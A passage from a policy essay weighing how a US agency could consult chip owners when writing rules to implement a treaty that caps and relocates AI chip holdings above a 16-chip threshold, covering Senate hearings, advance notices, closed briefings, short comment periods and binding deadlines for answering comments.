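Ratification is the best time to argue about the 16-chip threshold, because the Senate can still refuse its consent or attach conditions. A hearing could include a university and a small cloud company as well as the largest chip owners. But senators choose the witnesses and do not have to answer written submissions, and most witnesses would testify before anyone had drafted the declaration form. A president who made the agreement without the Senate might avoid this stage, although Congress could still hold hearings on the implementing act.

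An advance notice would help more with the details. On the day of signature, the agency could publish draft definitions and ask specific questions, such as how long a hospital needs to shut down its servers safely or how to treat an owner with exactly 16 chips. The notice could leave out inspection methods, so evaders would learn little from it that they could not already learn from the treaty. It might not count as a formal proposal, but in the implementing act Congress could treat comments received since signature as comments on the rule and require the agency to answer the significant ones when it publishes the rule.

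Technical consultation is quick and can take place in private. BIS already discusses the background to its controls with its advisory committees, partly in closed sessions. For a consolidation rule, it should also consult people who run small clusters and the technicians who would have to unplug and reinstall the hardware. The 2022 export rule shows the risk of relying on such consultation alone. These meetings also would not satisfy the APA. TSA consulted airport operators but not the public, and that was not enough.

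Closed briefings suit evidence that the agency cannot publish, such as an intelligence report on smuggling. But they mostly carry information from the government to the owners, and owners who attend may be unable to discuss what they heard with their own engineers. The White House review is more open, because it appears on a public list and members of the public can ask to meet the officials reviewing a significant rule. Owners would lose the chance to request these meetings if the agency used the foreign affairs exemption to avoid the review, so the agency may want to submit the rule voluntarily and ask for a fast decision.

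A very short comment period is also possible. When the Federal Communications Commission deletes outdated regulations by direct final rule, people have ten days after publication to object, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The agency issuing the chip rule could not promise to withdraw a treaty obligation if someone objected, but it could publish the relocation duty with a delayed start, take comments for ten days and spend five more correcting the text. These 15 days would just fit if the agency issued an interim final rule on day one, because the moves would otherwise finish 15 days before the deadline. Ten days would still be hard on a laboratory with no lawyer, so the agency should accept comments by telephone and in plain language.

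An expiry date on the transfer ban would force the agency to decide again whether to keep it, with some experience of how the rule had worked. But an agency can renew a temporary rule repeatedly without responding to public comments. The United States could also breach the treaty if the rule expired because officials were late in renewing it.

A binding date for answering comments deals more directly with the problem of the 64 interim rules that had no final version. A promise in the introduction to a rule is usually only a statement of intent. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take an overdue step only if the step is specific and the law requires it. The agency should therefore put the date in the regulation itself, or Congress should put it in the implementing act. For example, the agency might have to answer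 significant comments within 30 days after the comment period closes. If it missed that date, owners who had objected could keep their servers sealed in place until they received an answer, while their declarations and the transfer ban stayed in force. That would give officials a reason to reply before the treaty deadline without releasing any chips from control.
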